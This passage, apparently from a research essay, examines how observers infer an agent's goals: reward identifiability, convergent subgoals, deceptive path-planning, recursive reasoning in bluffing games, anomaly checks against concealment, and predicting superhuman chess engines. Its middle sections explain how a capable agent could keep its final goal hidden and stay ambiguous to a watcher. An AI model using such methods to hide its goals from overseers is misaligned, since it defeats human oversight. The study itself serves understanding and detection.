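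The size of c matters because the usual way to turn simplicity into a prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit of length. An explanation only 10 bits longer than the simplest one is nearly as simple, but it starts out about a thousand times less likely. The sensible explanation might be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, in which case the degenerate ones, which need the behaviour as an ingredient, would be slightly longer. The theorems don't rule this out; only the conjecture does, and the support for it is informal.

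The reversed explanation, in which the player wants to lose but always picks the worst move for losing, is harder to rule out. A program that scores a win as +1 and a loss as −1 and picks the move with the highest score is as long as one that scores a win as −1 and a loss as +1 and picks the move with the lowest. Simplicity therefore gives the observer no reason to prefer either explanation, although the player's goal is to win in one and to lose in the other.

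Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't penalise the indifferent planner, which just runs the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate explanations, but it would still allow mixtures that use the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy one in the rest.

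None of this prevents the observer from predicting the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann assume perfect prediction, and the observer still cannot determine the agent's goal.

### Normative assumptions

Yet people constantly judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that they did not learn from observation. These "normative assumptions" are beliefs about which goals are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The infants who inferred that a character valued what it worked hardest to reach were presumably relying on one such assumption, that agents prefer to avoid effort.

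Researchers cannot establish such an assumption by observing behaviour, but they can test how well it works when they already know the goal. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested the assumption that people choose among familiar routines as well as single steps. A taxi driver might reach a customer by first driving to work, because the driver knows that route. An observer who evaluates each turn separately could conclude that the driver enjoys the detour. Cundy and Filan tried their method on Wikispeedia, a game in which players click through links to get from one Wikipedia article to another. Allowing for routines made the method considerably better at predicting which article a player was heading for.

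In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated agents with systematic biases, such as optimism or short-sightedness, and tried to infer their rewards. Treating a biased agent as noisily rational sometimes gave worse results than ignoring its behaviour and keeping the prior.

Chan and colleagues used simulations partly because nobody can directly observe a real person's reward function. Checking an inference against what people say they want assumes that they report their wants correctly. Wikispeedia avoids this problem because the game assigns the target, but most real-life situations have no assigned target. Success in games is therefore some reason to trust a normative assumption, but applying it where the goal is unknown requires a further assumption.

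### What stays uncertain when the agent plans perfectly

Behaviour reveals much more about an agent's goal when the observer knows that the agent plans perfectly. A goal is identifiable from a given kind of evidence if enough of that evidence would single it out, and a perfect planner's behaviour comes fairly close to doing so.

In 2000, Ng and Russell described all the reward functions that could explain a perfect planner's policy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. A reward function qualifies if, in every situation s and for every available action a,

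Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a)

where Q is the value of taking an action now and following the policy from then on. In other words, the agent never gains by departing from its policy for one step. Many reward functions usually pass this test, and one that is zero everywhere always does.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates the harmless part of this ambiguity from the part that matters. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four situations express the same preferences as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, so no experiment can distinguish them, and the difference is harmless. The ambiguity matters when two different goals call for the same behaviour, as when the café and the library both lie to the west. An observer can resolve it by watching the agent somewhere else. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can freely choose where each action leads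 needs only a small number of such experiments, which grows logarithmically, to recover the reward function as fully as theory allows. The all-zero reward function still fits afterwards, so the observer has to assume that the agent wants something.

An observer who cannot arrange experiments has to live with more ambiguity. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly how much remains after unlimited data from a single environment. One source is potential shaping, which changes the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′ as follows:

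R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ assigns an arbitrary number to each situation. In effect, the agent receives a bonus on entering a room and loses it on leaving, plus an amount to account for the delay, so the bonus never gives it a reason to change its plans. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that no statistical method could detect such a bonus, because the data would be identical with or without it.

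Another kind of ambiguity is more harmful because it can make an observer's predictions fail when the environment changes. In the example of the meadow and the swamp, an agent with rewards of +100 and −100 treats the evenly balanced path just as an agent that cares about neither place does, so an observer could predict both perfectly. If someone then drains part of the swamp so that the path leads to the meadow 90 per cent of the time, the path is worth +80 to the first agent and still nothing to the second. Watching in several environments helps here too. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a proof that, if the environments differ enough in where actions lead, what the observer learns will carry over to new ones even if it doesn't fully determine the reward function.

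Armstrong and Mindermann's problem is worse than any of these because observing the agent in more environments may not solve it. When the observer doesn't know how the agent plans, a surprising choice in a new environment might reflect either the agent's goal or another flaw in its planning.

### When strength helps the observer

A strong agent's goal can therefore be easier to identify than a weak one's. A beginner who captures a pawn instead of giving checkmate probably missed the mate, but a grandmaster who does so with plenty of time on the clock probably didn't want the game to end. Likewise, after the woman walking toward a café or a library takes one step west, an observer who knows that β = 1 is 88 per cent sure she is going to the café, while one who knows that β = 3 is 99.8 per cent sure.

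This advantage is limited because the observer has to know how a skilled agent would pursue each goal, and a weaker observer often doesn't. Perfect planning also hides how strongly the agent prefers one option to another, since she picks the better one whether she prefers it slightly or enormously. An agent who sometimes makes mistakes will make fewer of them when more is at stake, so her mistakes give evidence of how much she cares. Skalse and colleagues find that noisily rational behaviour leaves less ambiguity about the reward function than optimal behaviour does.

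Chan and colleagues also found in simulations that an agent's goals can be easier to infer when it has flaws the observer understands than when it is perfectly rational. They gave agents one of 64 possible reward functions in each of 20 small random worlds, and told the observer how each agent planned. For every type of bias except one, some setting revealed the reward better after 30 steps than perfect rationality did. In a driving example, two far-sighted drivers with different attitudes to speed behaved identically, but when both were short-sighted, the one who valued speed began to overtake. An agent's strength therefore helps the observer mainly when the alternative is an agent with unknown flaws.

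### Does competence presuppose the goal?

An observer can judge whether an agent is near-optimal only relative to a goal. A chess rating summarises results, so a high one is evidence of skill only if the player was trying to win. If she was trying to lose, the same rating means she is very bad at losing. Someone who argues that her moves reveal what she wants because she is very skilled seems to have already assumed that she wants to win.

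The problem gets worse if the observer doesn't restrict the possible goals, because every policy is optimal for the goal of following that policy. McGregor and colleagues let the observer choose the agent's beliefs as well as its goal, and find that many different combinations usually make the same behaviour optimal. The observer therefore learns nothing from being told that an agent is near-optimal without limits on the allowed goals and beliefs. Newer methods need a starting point of this kind too. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), which infers what players in a game want, assumes that some of them play approximately optimally.

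The observer can still estimate goal and skill together, using a much weaker assumption than knowledge of the goal. Suppose a player chooses 20 times between a winning move and a losing one, and picks the winning move 19 times. Assume only that she is no worse than chance at getting what she wants. If she wants to lose, she picks the winning move at most half the time, so the probability of her exact sequence of choices is at most (½)²⁰, or about one in a million. If she wants to win and finds the right move 95 per cent of the time, the probability is 0.95¹⁹ × 0.05, or about 1.9 per cent. That is some 20,000 times higher, so the same choices show both that she wants to win and that she is good at it.

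The charge of circularity is therefore logically right, since the assumption that she does no worse than chance is itself normative and directly contradicts the reversed explanation. But it is a weak assumption, and most people would accept it for any agent that somebody had trained or that had survived by using its intelligence. It is less useful for telling similar goals apart. Someone who wants to win and someone who wants to win elegantly would both do better than chance, and they might make the same 20 choices.

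Independent evidence of competence would help most with such cases. An observer can measure some capacities without knowing the goal, such as how many positions a chess program examines per move. A high number makes an oversight less likely, although it doesn't show what the program is using its capacity for. An observer could also set the agent other tasks. If a player cooperates, for example, the observer could ask her to lose. If she can do so quickly whenever asked, she clearly has control over her results, so her usual wins are unlikely to be failed attempts at losing.

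Consistency is another kind of evidence. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) gives a set of inequalities that an agent's choices across several environments satisfy if and only if they are consistent with maximising some utility function, allowing for the effort of paying attention. An observer can run this test without first naming the goal, and the result is a range of possible utility functions. Passing is evidence of competence only if the test was hard to pass. For example, any behaviour would pass if the observer allowed a separate reward for every action in every environment.

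Finally, the observer may be able to look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. He is unlikely to have them, but he has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. Calling is rational either way, so knowing that she is competent isn't enough to identify her goal. Examining her decision procedure could be, because it estimates her chances from the cards if she wants the money and from Bob's behaviour if she wants to flatter him. But the observer would have to be sure that the part labelled as an estimate from the cards is one.

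## Shared subgoals and deliberate concealment

An observer can know exactly how an agent plans and still learn little about its final goal. This happens when many different goals would lead an agent to take the same steps, or when the agent knows someone is watching and chooses its actions partly for their effect on the observer.

### Steps that suit almost any goal

Suppose a woman moves to a new town, and an observer wants to know whether she plans to open a bakery or run for mayor. Either way, she will want to save money and get to know people. Assume that a future baker saves money in 90 per cent of weeks and a future candidate in 88 per cent. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one goal divided by its probability under the other. For a week in which she saves, the ratio is 0.90/0.88, or about 1.02, so an observer who began by giving the bakery a 50 per cent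 chance would raise it to 50.6 per cent.

Watching for longer hardly helps, because the weeks in which she saves nothing are slight evidence for the other goal. After 100 weeks, 90 of them with savings, the observer would put the probability that she wants a bakery at 55 per cent. If the observer's estimates are off by two percentage points, even that small shift may be in the wrong direction. But if 30 per cent of future bakers and 1 per cent of future candidates would buy a commercial oven, seeing her buy one would be enough to raise the probability from 50 to 97 per cent.

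Philosophers call a subgoal like saving money a convergent instrumental goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defines this roughly as a subgoal that an agent with randomly generated final goals would be more likely than not to pursue. The usual examples are survival, resources and better technology. An observer who knows nothing about an agent's final goal can still predict that it will pursue these subgoals, but learns little about the final goal from seeing it do so, because agents with many other final goals would pursue them too.

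The more widely agents share a subgoal, the less an observer learns from seeing an agent pursue it. If all final goals are initially equally likely and 99 per cent of them call for gathering resources, an observer who sees an agent gathering resources can rule out only 1 per cent of the goals. If 60 per cent call for it, the observer can rule out 40 per cent. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the philosopher Gallow argues that random desires bias agents toward particular choices but don't guarantee them. That helps observers a little, though ruling out 40 per cent of a thousand goals still leaves 600.

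An observer can learn more about an agent's goals from how much money or power it gathers than from the fact that it gathers any. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that even if power is useful for many goals, that doesn't determine how much of it an agent will seek. Most people want a salary, few rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to control humanity. A woman saving for an oven, for example, will probably stop when she can afford one.

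### Why final goals may be easy to hide

These facts support an argument that a capable agent's final goal could stay hidden for most of the time the agent pursues it, even if the agent doesn't try to hide it.

Actions reveal an agent's subgoals more directly than the goals those subgoals serve. Somebody who sees the woman move to a cheaper flat and work overtime soon knows that she is saving. After that, learning more about how she saves may not help them work out why.

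Many of the most widely useful resources are also easy to exchange. Flour is for baking, but money can buy flour or campaign posters, so its form gives no clue to how it will be used. Energy and computing power are similar, and agents who need them have a reason to make them even easier to convert.

Shared subgoals also make up a larger share of any one agent's subgoals than of the full list across all agents. If 100 agents each have five subgoals that all of them share and five that no other agent has, the full list contains 505 subgoals. Only about 1 per cent of these are shared, but they make up half of each agent's subgoals. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. It also explains why the average class size is larger when students report it than when their university does, since large classes contain more of the students.

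The last premise is that most of the work toward an ambitious goal is preparation. Somebody solving a puzzle, for example, may think for ten minutes and then move the pieces for ten seconds. If ambitious goals are generally like this, an agent could get most of the way to a goal that the observer would reject while acting almost entirely as an agent with an acceptable goal might. The argument depends heavily on this premise, which is a conjecture. It seems plausible for goals that mainly require money and knowledge, but less so for goals that require specialised equipment, such as a baker's oven.

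Weaker observers may also have the most trouble understanding the behaviour that distinguishes an agent's goal from their own, because people best understand activities that serve their own aims. For example, a visitor who didn't know what a vote was could watch a candidate's whole election campaign and conclude only that she liked shaking hands.

An observer can still get some evidence about the final goal. A subgoal is evidence against any final goal it would damage, so somebody who buys a house probably doesn't plan to emigrate next year. A resource that is hard to exchange is also informative, since a person who stores diesel probably owns something that burns it. The smaller steps toward a subgoal can help too, such as the woman's choice to earn her savings by working nights in a bakery rather than a bar. Finally, an agent's style of planning may correlate with certain kinds of goal.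 Somebody who makes ten-year plans presumably wants something that takes ten years, although this clue is less reliable if the agent can change its own habits of thought.

### How late a goal can become apparent

Masters and Sardina (2017), in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, worked out how long a traveller can keep an observer guessing. They imagine a convoy that is taking a VIP to one of five places, while somebody watches who will send an assassin once the destination is clear. For each possible destination g, the observer calculates

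cost difference = (cheapest cost from here to g) − (cheapest cost from the start to g)

and treats the destination with the lowest figure as the most probable. In effect, the observer asks which destination the traveller has come closest to reaching, compared with where they started. Only the present position matters, not the route. Masters and Sardina call a step truthful if the real destination is more probable than every other one, and deceptive if it isn't.

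Let a be the distance from the start to the real destination, b the distance from the start to a decoy, and c the distance between the two destinations. Somewhere on the shortest route between them, the observer finds both equally probable. Call that point's distance from the real destination β, so that its distance from the decoy is c − β. Setting the two cost differences equal gives

β − a = (c − β) − b

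β = (c + a − b)/2

Whenever the traveller is less than β from the real destination, their position favours it over the decoy, whatever route they took. With several decoys, the smallest β applies.

In the earlier example of the café five blocks west and the library five blocks east, a walker who wants the café has a = b = 5 and c = 10. That makes β = 5, so her first step reveals her goal. If the library is six blocks west, one block past the café, then β = (1 + 5 − 6)/2 = 0, and the observer can't tell which place she wants until she stops at the café. If she wants the library, β is 1, and she reveals her goal when she walks past the café.

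Cost can be measured in work as well as distance. Suppose the bakery and the campaign need the same 90 days of preparation, followed by 10 days of work specific to each. The two cost differences are then equal on each of the first 90 days. This observer therefore cannot tell the goals apart until 90 per cent of the work is done, even though the woman has spent no extra days hiding her goal.

Ordinary routes can be ambiguous too. Masters and Sardina generated 50 shortest paths on video game maps, each with four possible destinations. Halfway to the distance at which the real destination had to become apparent, 40 per cent of the paths were still at a deceptive step.

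The formula guarantees the observer some warning whenever β is above zero, but only if the observer has the right map and list of destinations. A shortcut the observer doesn't know about, like the one to the gold, could remove that warning. Even after a truthful step, the real destination is only the most probable one, not certain. Masters and Sardina also assume a naive observer who doesn't expect deception.

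### Depth of recursive reasoning

A less naive observer has to consider what the agent thinks about the observer. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who waves to a friend in the street and gets no wave back. The simplest explanation is that the friend didn't see the wave. A more elaborate one is that the friend saw it and chose to ignore it. An even more elaborate one is that the friend came to that street on purpose, planning to cause hurt by pretending not to see. Each explanation adds a layer to the friend's thinking about what somebody else is thinking. The depth of an agent's recursive reasoning is the number of such layers it can handle.

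Alon and colleagues number levels of reasoning about others from −1, for an agent that doesn't think about other minds. A level-0 agent infers what others want from their actions, but assumes that the others aren't thinking about it. This is ordinary goal inference. A level-1 agent knows that a level-0 observer is drawing such inferences and takes them into account when it plans. A level-2 agent expects level-1 agents to plan this way.

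In these models, an observer cannot represent what a higher-level agent is doing, because every agent pictures others as exactly one level below itself. A level-0 observer's picture of an agent therefore cannot include the agent's beliefs about the observer. To add them, the observer would need to model an agent that has a complete model of the observer, including the model the observer is building, and so on without end. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* (Top, Verbrugge and de Weerd, 2026) builds a similar restriction into a formal logic, in which somebody who reasons at order m cannot attribute order m or higher to anyone else. So the true explanation is never among the candidates the observer considers.

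*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) simulates a shopper who walks to either an apple or an orange while a seller watches. The seller then sets prices for a second purchase. The distances to the two fruits add up to 10, and so do the values she places on them. A level −1 shopper usually takes the apple if its value to her is greater than its distance. If she walks eight steps for it, a level-0 seller concludes that it is worth at least 8 to her and charges slightly less than that.

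A level-1 shopper foresees this. When the apple is very close, she takes it even if she prefers the orange, so that the seller will charge less for the orange later. Her choice then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence of which fruit she prefers. A level-2 seller expects the trick and ignores the choice of a nearby apple. But if the shopper walks a long way for the apple, the seller takes this as very strong evidence that she likes apples, because a bluffing shopper would have taken the nearby orange. A level-3 shopper can do little against this seller, so the advantage of extra depth shrinks quickly, at least in this game.

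People don't have a fixed level. Alon and colleagues cite an estimate that people reason to an average depth of 1.6 levels, while Top and colleagues report that the limit varies with the task and that training and prompting can improve performance. Reasoning more deeply takes more computation. If there are M possible types of opponent, an agent at level k has to solve Mᵏ planning problems, which is 1,000 for ten types at level 3. A large capability gap also doesn't by itself mean that the agent reasons more deeply than the observer, because depth is different from skill. For example, a chess grandmaster may be no better than a beginner at guessing what other people think of her.

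### Noticing that no explanation fits

An observer who cannot work out what a deeper agent is doing may still notice that something is wrong. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) builds a defence on this idea and tests it in simulations of the ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money, in steps of a tenth. The receiver can accept the split or refuse it, in which case both get nothing. The table shows how players of different depths behave against each other.

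| Depth | Player | How it plays | Its mistake about deeper or simpler players |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | Sender | Starts low and offers more after a refusal, or makes random offers | Doesn't consider what the receiver is thinking |
| 0 | Receiver | Refuses low offers if refusing will raise them, and accepts what it can get from a random sender | Takes a level-1 sender for a random one |
| 1 | Sender | Poses as a random sender, then offers little | Takes a level-2 receiver for a more demanding level-0 one |
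| 2 | Receiver | May pose as more demanding than it is | Looks for cunning in simple senders |

The level-1 sender opens with a fairly generous offer. A simple sender that responds to refusals would almost never do that, so the level-0 receiver concludes that the offers are random and that refusing is pointless. The low offers that follow don't change this conclusion, because a random sender is equally likely to make any of the 11 possible offers. Every sequence of 12 offers therefore has the same probability, (1/11)¹², including one of almost entirely low offers. On average, the sender kept 40 to 70 per cent more than the receiver expected.

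As a defence, the receiver checks whether any type of sender it can imagine would typically produce a record like this one. Bayes' rule alone doesn't test this, because it finds the hypothesis that explains the record best, which may still be a poor explanation. For example, twelve heads in a row are exactly as likely as any other particular sequence of twelve flips of a fair coin, yet most people who saw them would start to doubt the coin.

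The receiver does this by simulating many games against each type of sender. It compresses each simulated series of offers with gzip, a file-compression program, and compares the results with those for the real series. A repetitive series shrinks more than a random one should. The receiver also compares its total earnings with those in the simulations. A random sender's offers average 0.5, so a receiver who accepts them all can expect about 6 units over 12 rounds, with a standard deviation of 1.1. A receiver who got 0.4 in the first round and 0.1 in every other round would have only 1.5 units, about four standard deviations below the expected total.

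The receiver permanently rules out any type that fails either check. Once it has ruled out every type, it refuses all further offers. This hurts both players, so a sender that can foresee it has a reason not to provoke it. In simulations, the defence reduced the ratio of the sender's total earnings to the receiver's by more than 40 per cent. The sender still posed as random, but it had to make more varied offers and give more away. The defence made concealment less profitable, but the receiver never learned the sender's real goal.

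In the gold and silver example, the same check would have led the observer with the faulty map to reject both explanations, including the one that Bayes' rule favoured. On that map, a silver-seeker turns right less than 2 per cent of the time, so the chance of five or more right turns in 40 trips is about 0.07 per cent. A gold-seeker would hardly ever turn left, so 35 left turns are even less likely.

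### The cost of false suspicion

But the agent in that example just knew a shortcut and wasn't hiding anything. If no hypothesis explains the record, the observer's model is missing something, and a weaker observer's model may be missing a great deal. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary error in the model could trigger their defence too.

Strict settings also often flagged senders whose offers really were random. The receiver then refused every offer and lost the half unit per round it could have expected to earn. Against one of the level-1 senders, some settings cut the receiver's own earnings by more than half. No setting was best against every type of sender.

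False alarms matter more when concealment is rare. Suppose one agent in 100 is hiding its goal, and a check catches 90 per cent of these agents but also flags 5 per cent of the others. Out of 1,000 agents, the check flags 9 that are hiding their goals and about 50 that aren't, so only about 15 per cent of the flagged agents are hiding anything. That share is probably lower when the capability gap is large, because an honest agent's best moves will also look strange to the observer.

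Deeper reasoning can also make inference slower or less accurate. In the simulations in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing*, a level-0 receiver took two rounds on average to recognise a random sender, while a level-2 receiver took five because it had to consider that the randomness might be a trick. The level-2 receiver did worse against a simple sender that starts low and raises its offer when refused. It expected a level-1 sender to open generously as part of a bluff, so it decided that the low offers were random and accepted most of them. The sender therefore had no reason to raise its offers, and the receiver never saw the evidence that it was wrong. Refusing a single low offer would have lost it very little and shown that this sender responds to refusals.

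## Predicting the moves of superhuman game programs

An observer already knows that a chess or Go program is trying to win, and only has to predict its moves or the result of the game. These programs are much stronger than any person, so they show how well people can make each kind of prediction when the capability gap is very large.

### Unpredictable moves and predictable results

In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, is better than a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays too badly to tell the two apart by their moves. He would guess the same next move for either player, whichever looked best to him, yet he expects Kasparov to win. He compares this to having a friend drive him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict the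 friend's turns, but he is sure the car will reach the airport.

*Vinge's Principle*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, explains why a superhuman program's moves should be hard to predict. Anyone who always knew where Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov in 1997, was about to move could play at least as well by making those moves. A weaker player therefore can't know all of Deep Blue's moves in advance.

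This argument is sound, but it rules out less than it may seem to. A reader's comment under the article objects that a person could work through Deep Blue's program by hand and get its exact moves. That would take impossibly long, so the principle is about what an observer can work out unaided in the time available. It also doesn't apply to games simple enough for the observer to play perfectly, such as noughts and crosses. And it allows an observer to predict most of a program's moves, because someone who foresees 39 moves out of 40 could still lose by getting the other one wrong. Finding out how often people can predict a stronger player's moves therefore requires measurement.

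A companion article, Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, describes how an observer becomes less sure of an agent's moves and more sure of the result as the agent gets smarter. The article illustrates this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities that the observer assigns to Deep Blue's possible moves. The observer's forecast of the next move is then the same for both programs, but the observer expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A move that the observer thought unlikely is probably better than it looks if Deep Blue makes it, but probably just a bad move if RandomBlue does.

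Predicting the result depends on three assumptions. For the drive to the airport, Yudkowsky states that the friend wants the passenger to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city. He also says he can predict the result of Kasparov's game because he knows Kasparov's goal. If the friend were secretly a kidnapper, good driving would make the passenger less likely to reach the airport. So an observer can't use this half of the argument to infer what a stronger agent wants, because it takes the goal as given.

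Arbital suggests that an observer might also infer an agent's goal from its results. If the results of the agent's past actions have a short description, the observer can guess that the description matches the goal and expect similar results in future. Suppose somebody follows a driver on 20 trips, by 20 different routes, and every trip ends at the airport. They now have good evidence that the driver was trying to get to the airport, even if they predicted none of the turns. This works best with capable agents, because they more often get the results they want.

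However, several short descriptions usually fit the same results. The driver may have been catching flights, dropping off passengers or going to work. Someone who didn't know the rules of chess might watch a champion win 20 games, notice that the champion usually finished with more pieces, and conclude that the aim was to capture pieces. Only the few games in which the champion gave up a queen to force checkmate would correct this mistake. Reasoning from results is also little help with an agent that has not yet produced any, or that will act only once.

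### How sure the result is

Eisma, Koerts and de Winter (2024), in *Turing Tests in Chess*, give an estimated Elo rating of over 3600 for Stockfish 16, the strongest chess program at the time. The highest rating any person has reached is 2882, by Magnus Carlsen in 2014. A more typical elite grandmaster has a rating of about 2760, the average for the strongest tournaments in Regan's *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* (2012). The gap between that grandmaster and a program rated 3600 is 840 points, so the grandmaster's expected score is

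1 / (1 + 10^(840/400)) = 0.008

or 0.8 per cent, which is about one draw in every 63 games. Carlsen at his peak could have expected 1.6 per cent.

These figures treat human and engine ratings as one scale, but they are separate scales. A rating only compares a player with others in the same pool, and people are rated mostly on games against people, while programs are rated mostly on games against programs. Even human scales differ. The University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), a set of course notes on chess ratings, puts Chess.com ratings at least 200 points above FIDE's. But the forecast that the program will win hardly depends on getting the scales right. If engine ratings were 100 points too high or too low compared with human ones, the grandmaster's expected score would still be only 1.4 or 0.4 per cent.

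The same notes use the Elo formula to estimate the highest rating a chess player could reach. If today's best programs could score 25 per cent against a perfect opponent, a plausible figure according to the notes, that opponent's rating would be at most about 200 points above theirs, in the 3800s. The capability gap between people and chess programs may therefore already be close to its maximum. There is no reason to expect such a low limit in most other tasks.

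### How often players choose the program's move

In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) compared the moves of tournament players with those of Rybka 3, a leading chess program of the time. They used more than 6,000 games between players of nearly equal rating, leaving out the first eight moves of each game, repeated positions, and positions in which one side was more than three pawns ahead. The table covers games from 2006 to 2009 and shows the move match, which is the share of positions in which the player's move was the program's first choice.

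| Players' rating | Move match |
| --- | --- |
| 1600 | 42.9% |
| 1800 | 45.4% |
| 2000 | 46.1% |
| 2200 | 48.3% |
| 2400 | 51.8% |
| 2600 | 54.2% |
| 2700 | 56.3% |

The move match rises by a little over one percentage point for every 100 rating points, but it is surprisingly low even at the top. One expert estimated that Rybka played at about 2650 to 2700 at the setting Regan and Haworth used, so the best players in the table were about as strong as the program. They still chose a different move 44 per cent of the time. Much of the disagreement at lower ratings is therefore probably unrelated to the capability gap.

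The move match is only a proxy for prediction, because the players were trying to find the best move rather than predict Rybka's. An observer like Yudkowsky, who can only guess that a stronger player will make the move he himself thinks best, would choose the same move for either task. A player who had studied the program might predict it better by allowing for its tendencies.

The difficulty of the positions matters too. Many have one obvious move, such as recapturing a piece, and a weak player who predicts it shows little insight into the program. In other positions, five moves may be almost equally good. Regan and Haworth would then expect players to choose each of them about 20 per cent of the time, so even someone who understood the position perfectly would often fail to predict the program's move.

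Regan and Haworth also fitted a formula for how players choose, a relative of noisy rationality:

p_i = p_0^(exp((δ_i/s)^c))

Here p_0 is the probability of the best move and p_i the probability of another move i. The loss δ_i is how much worse move i is, on a scale that counts a pawn for less when one side is already ahead. The parameters s and c describe the player's skill. Players rated 2700 had s = 0.078 and c = 0.503, and players rated 1600 had s = 0.165 and c = 0.431. If the position is level and there are only two possible moves, one a pawn worse than the other, then δ = 0.69, and the formula gives a player rated 2700 an 89 per cent chance of choosing the better move and a player rated 1600 a 79 per cent chance.

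A noisy rationality model treats the probability of a worse move as a multiple of the best move's probability. According to the University at Buffalo notes, such a model gets the frequencies of second and third choices badly wrong. An observer who relied on it could therefore draw the wrong conclusions from a player's second-best moves, even if the model predicted the best moves well.

### When programs disagree with each other

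*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) tested how well chess programs predict human moves. It used games from Lichess, a free chess website, with about 500,000 positions for each of nine rating bands between 1100 and 1900. Versions of the chess program Stockfish limited to different search depths chose the human's move 33 to 41 per cent of the time. Leela, an open-source program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, did so up to 46 per cent of the time. The researchers then built Maia, which learns from human games to imitate players of a particular strength, and it reached 53 per cent.

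How often Stockfish matches a player's moves is also how often that player would predict Stockfish correctly by guessing the move they would make themselves. For the version that searched 15 half-moves ahead, this was 41 per cent for players rated 1900 and about 36 per cent for those rated 1100, so an extra 800 rating points would improve such predictions by only about five percentage points.

The researchers also compared the programs with one another. This table shows how often several of them chose the same move as that version of Stockfish. Leela's ratings are on an internal scale and can't be compared with human ratings.

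| Program | Agreement with Stockfish at depth 15 |
| --- | --- |
| Leela 1000 | 23% |
| Leela 2200 | 35% |
| Leela 2700 | 40% |
| Leela 3200 | 47% |
| Maia imitating players rated 1100 | 42% |
| Maia imitating players rated 1900 | 46% |
| Stockfish at depth 1 | 45% |
| Stockfish at depth 5 | 47% |
| Stockfish at depth 11 | 69% |

Programs agreed with Stockfish at a high rate only when they used the same method and searched to a similar depth. The strongest version of Leela agreed with Stockfish hardly more often than an imitation of a 1900-rated amateur did, so being strong is not enough to predict another strong player. The shallow versions of Stockfish used the same method as the full version but did no better than Leela.

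Different programs can agree more often than this. According to the University at Buffalo notes, major engines agree on the best move about 75 per cent of the time at the depths Regan uses, perhaps because longer searches tend to reach the same conclusion. Even so, an observer who played as well as the best engines would apparently mispredict a rival engine about one time in four if they guessed the move they would play themselves.

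Prediction is difficult even for a stronger observer. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), a newer program, Allie, predicted 55.7 per cent of human moves, compared with 51.6 per cent for Maia. If programs trained on enormous numbers of human games predict only slightly more than half of people's moves, a person who predicts 40 per cent of an engine's moves isn't doing as badly as it sounds.

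### Can players tell that they are facing a machine?

An observer who can't predict an opponent's moves might still recognise what kind of opponent it is. Eisma and colleagues tested this with 24 chess players, whose average rating was 1564 on the Lichess scale. Each played eight games with five minutes per player: two against a person rated 1136, two against Maia imitating a player rated about 1100, two against a weakened Stockfish, and two against Stockfish at full strength. The experimenter made the opponent's moves at a rate of one every ten seconds so that players could not identify the machines by their speed. After each game, the players said whether they had faced a person or an engine.

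| Opponent | Players said "engine" | Players said "human" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person | 14 | 34 |
| Maia | 15 | 33 |
| Weakened Stockfish | 30 | 18 |
| Full-strength Stockfish | 36 | 12 |

Overall, the players were right in 60 per cent of games. They recognised full-strength Stockfish 75 per cent of the time, but judged Maia to be human about as often as the real person. Stronger players seemed better at spotting full-strength Stockfish and more likely to mistake Maia for a person, though neither correlation was statistically significant with so few players. The researchers suggest that strong players recognised Maia's moves as humanlike and didn't realise that an engine could play that way.

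The opponents also differed greatly in strength, which makes the results hard to interpret. The players almost always lost to full-strength Stockfish and usually beat Maia and the person. They may have guessed that an opponent was a machine if they lost badly and human if they won, which would require no understanding of the opponent's moves.

Players used words like "strange" and "weird" more often when they faced the weakened Stockfish than when they faced the full-strength version. The weakened version mixes very strong moves with deliberately inferior ones, so it behaves partly like Deep Blue and partly like RandomBlue. A weaker player often can't tell whether a surprising move from it is brilliant or bad.

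### How far ahead people look

In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how people predict moves in games they have never played. They made 121 variants of noughts and crosses with different boards and rules. Then 314 people watched recordings of beginners playing some of these games and, when a recording paused, judged how likely various next moves were.

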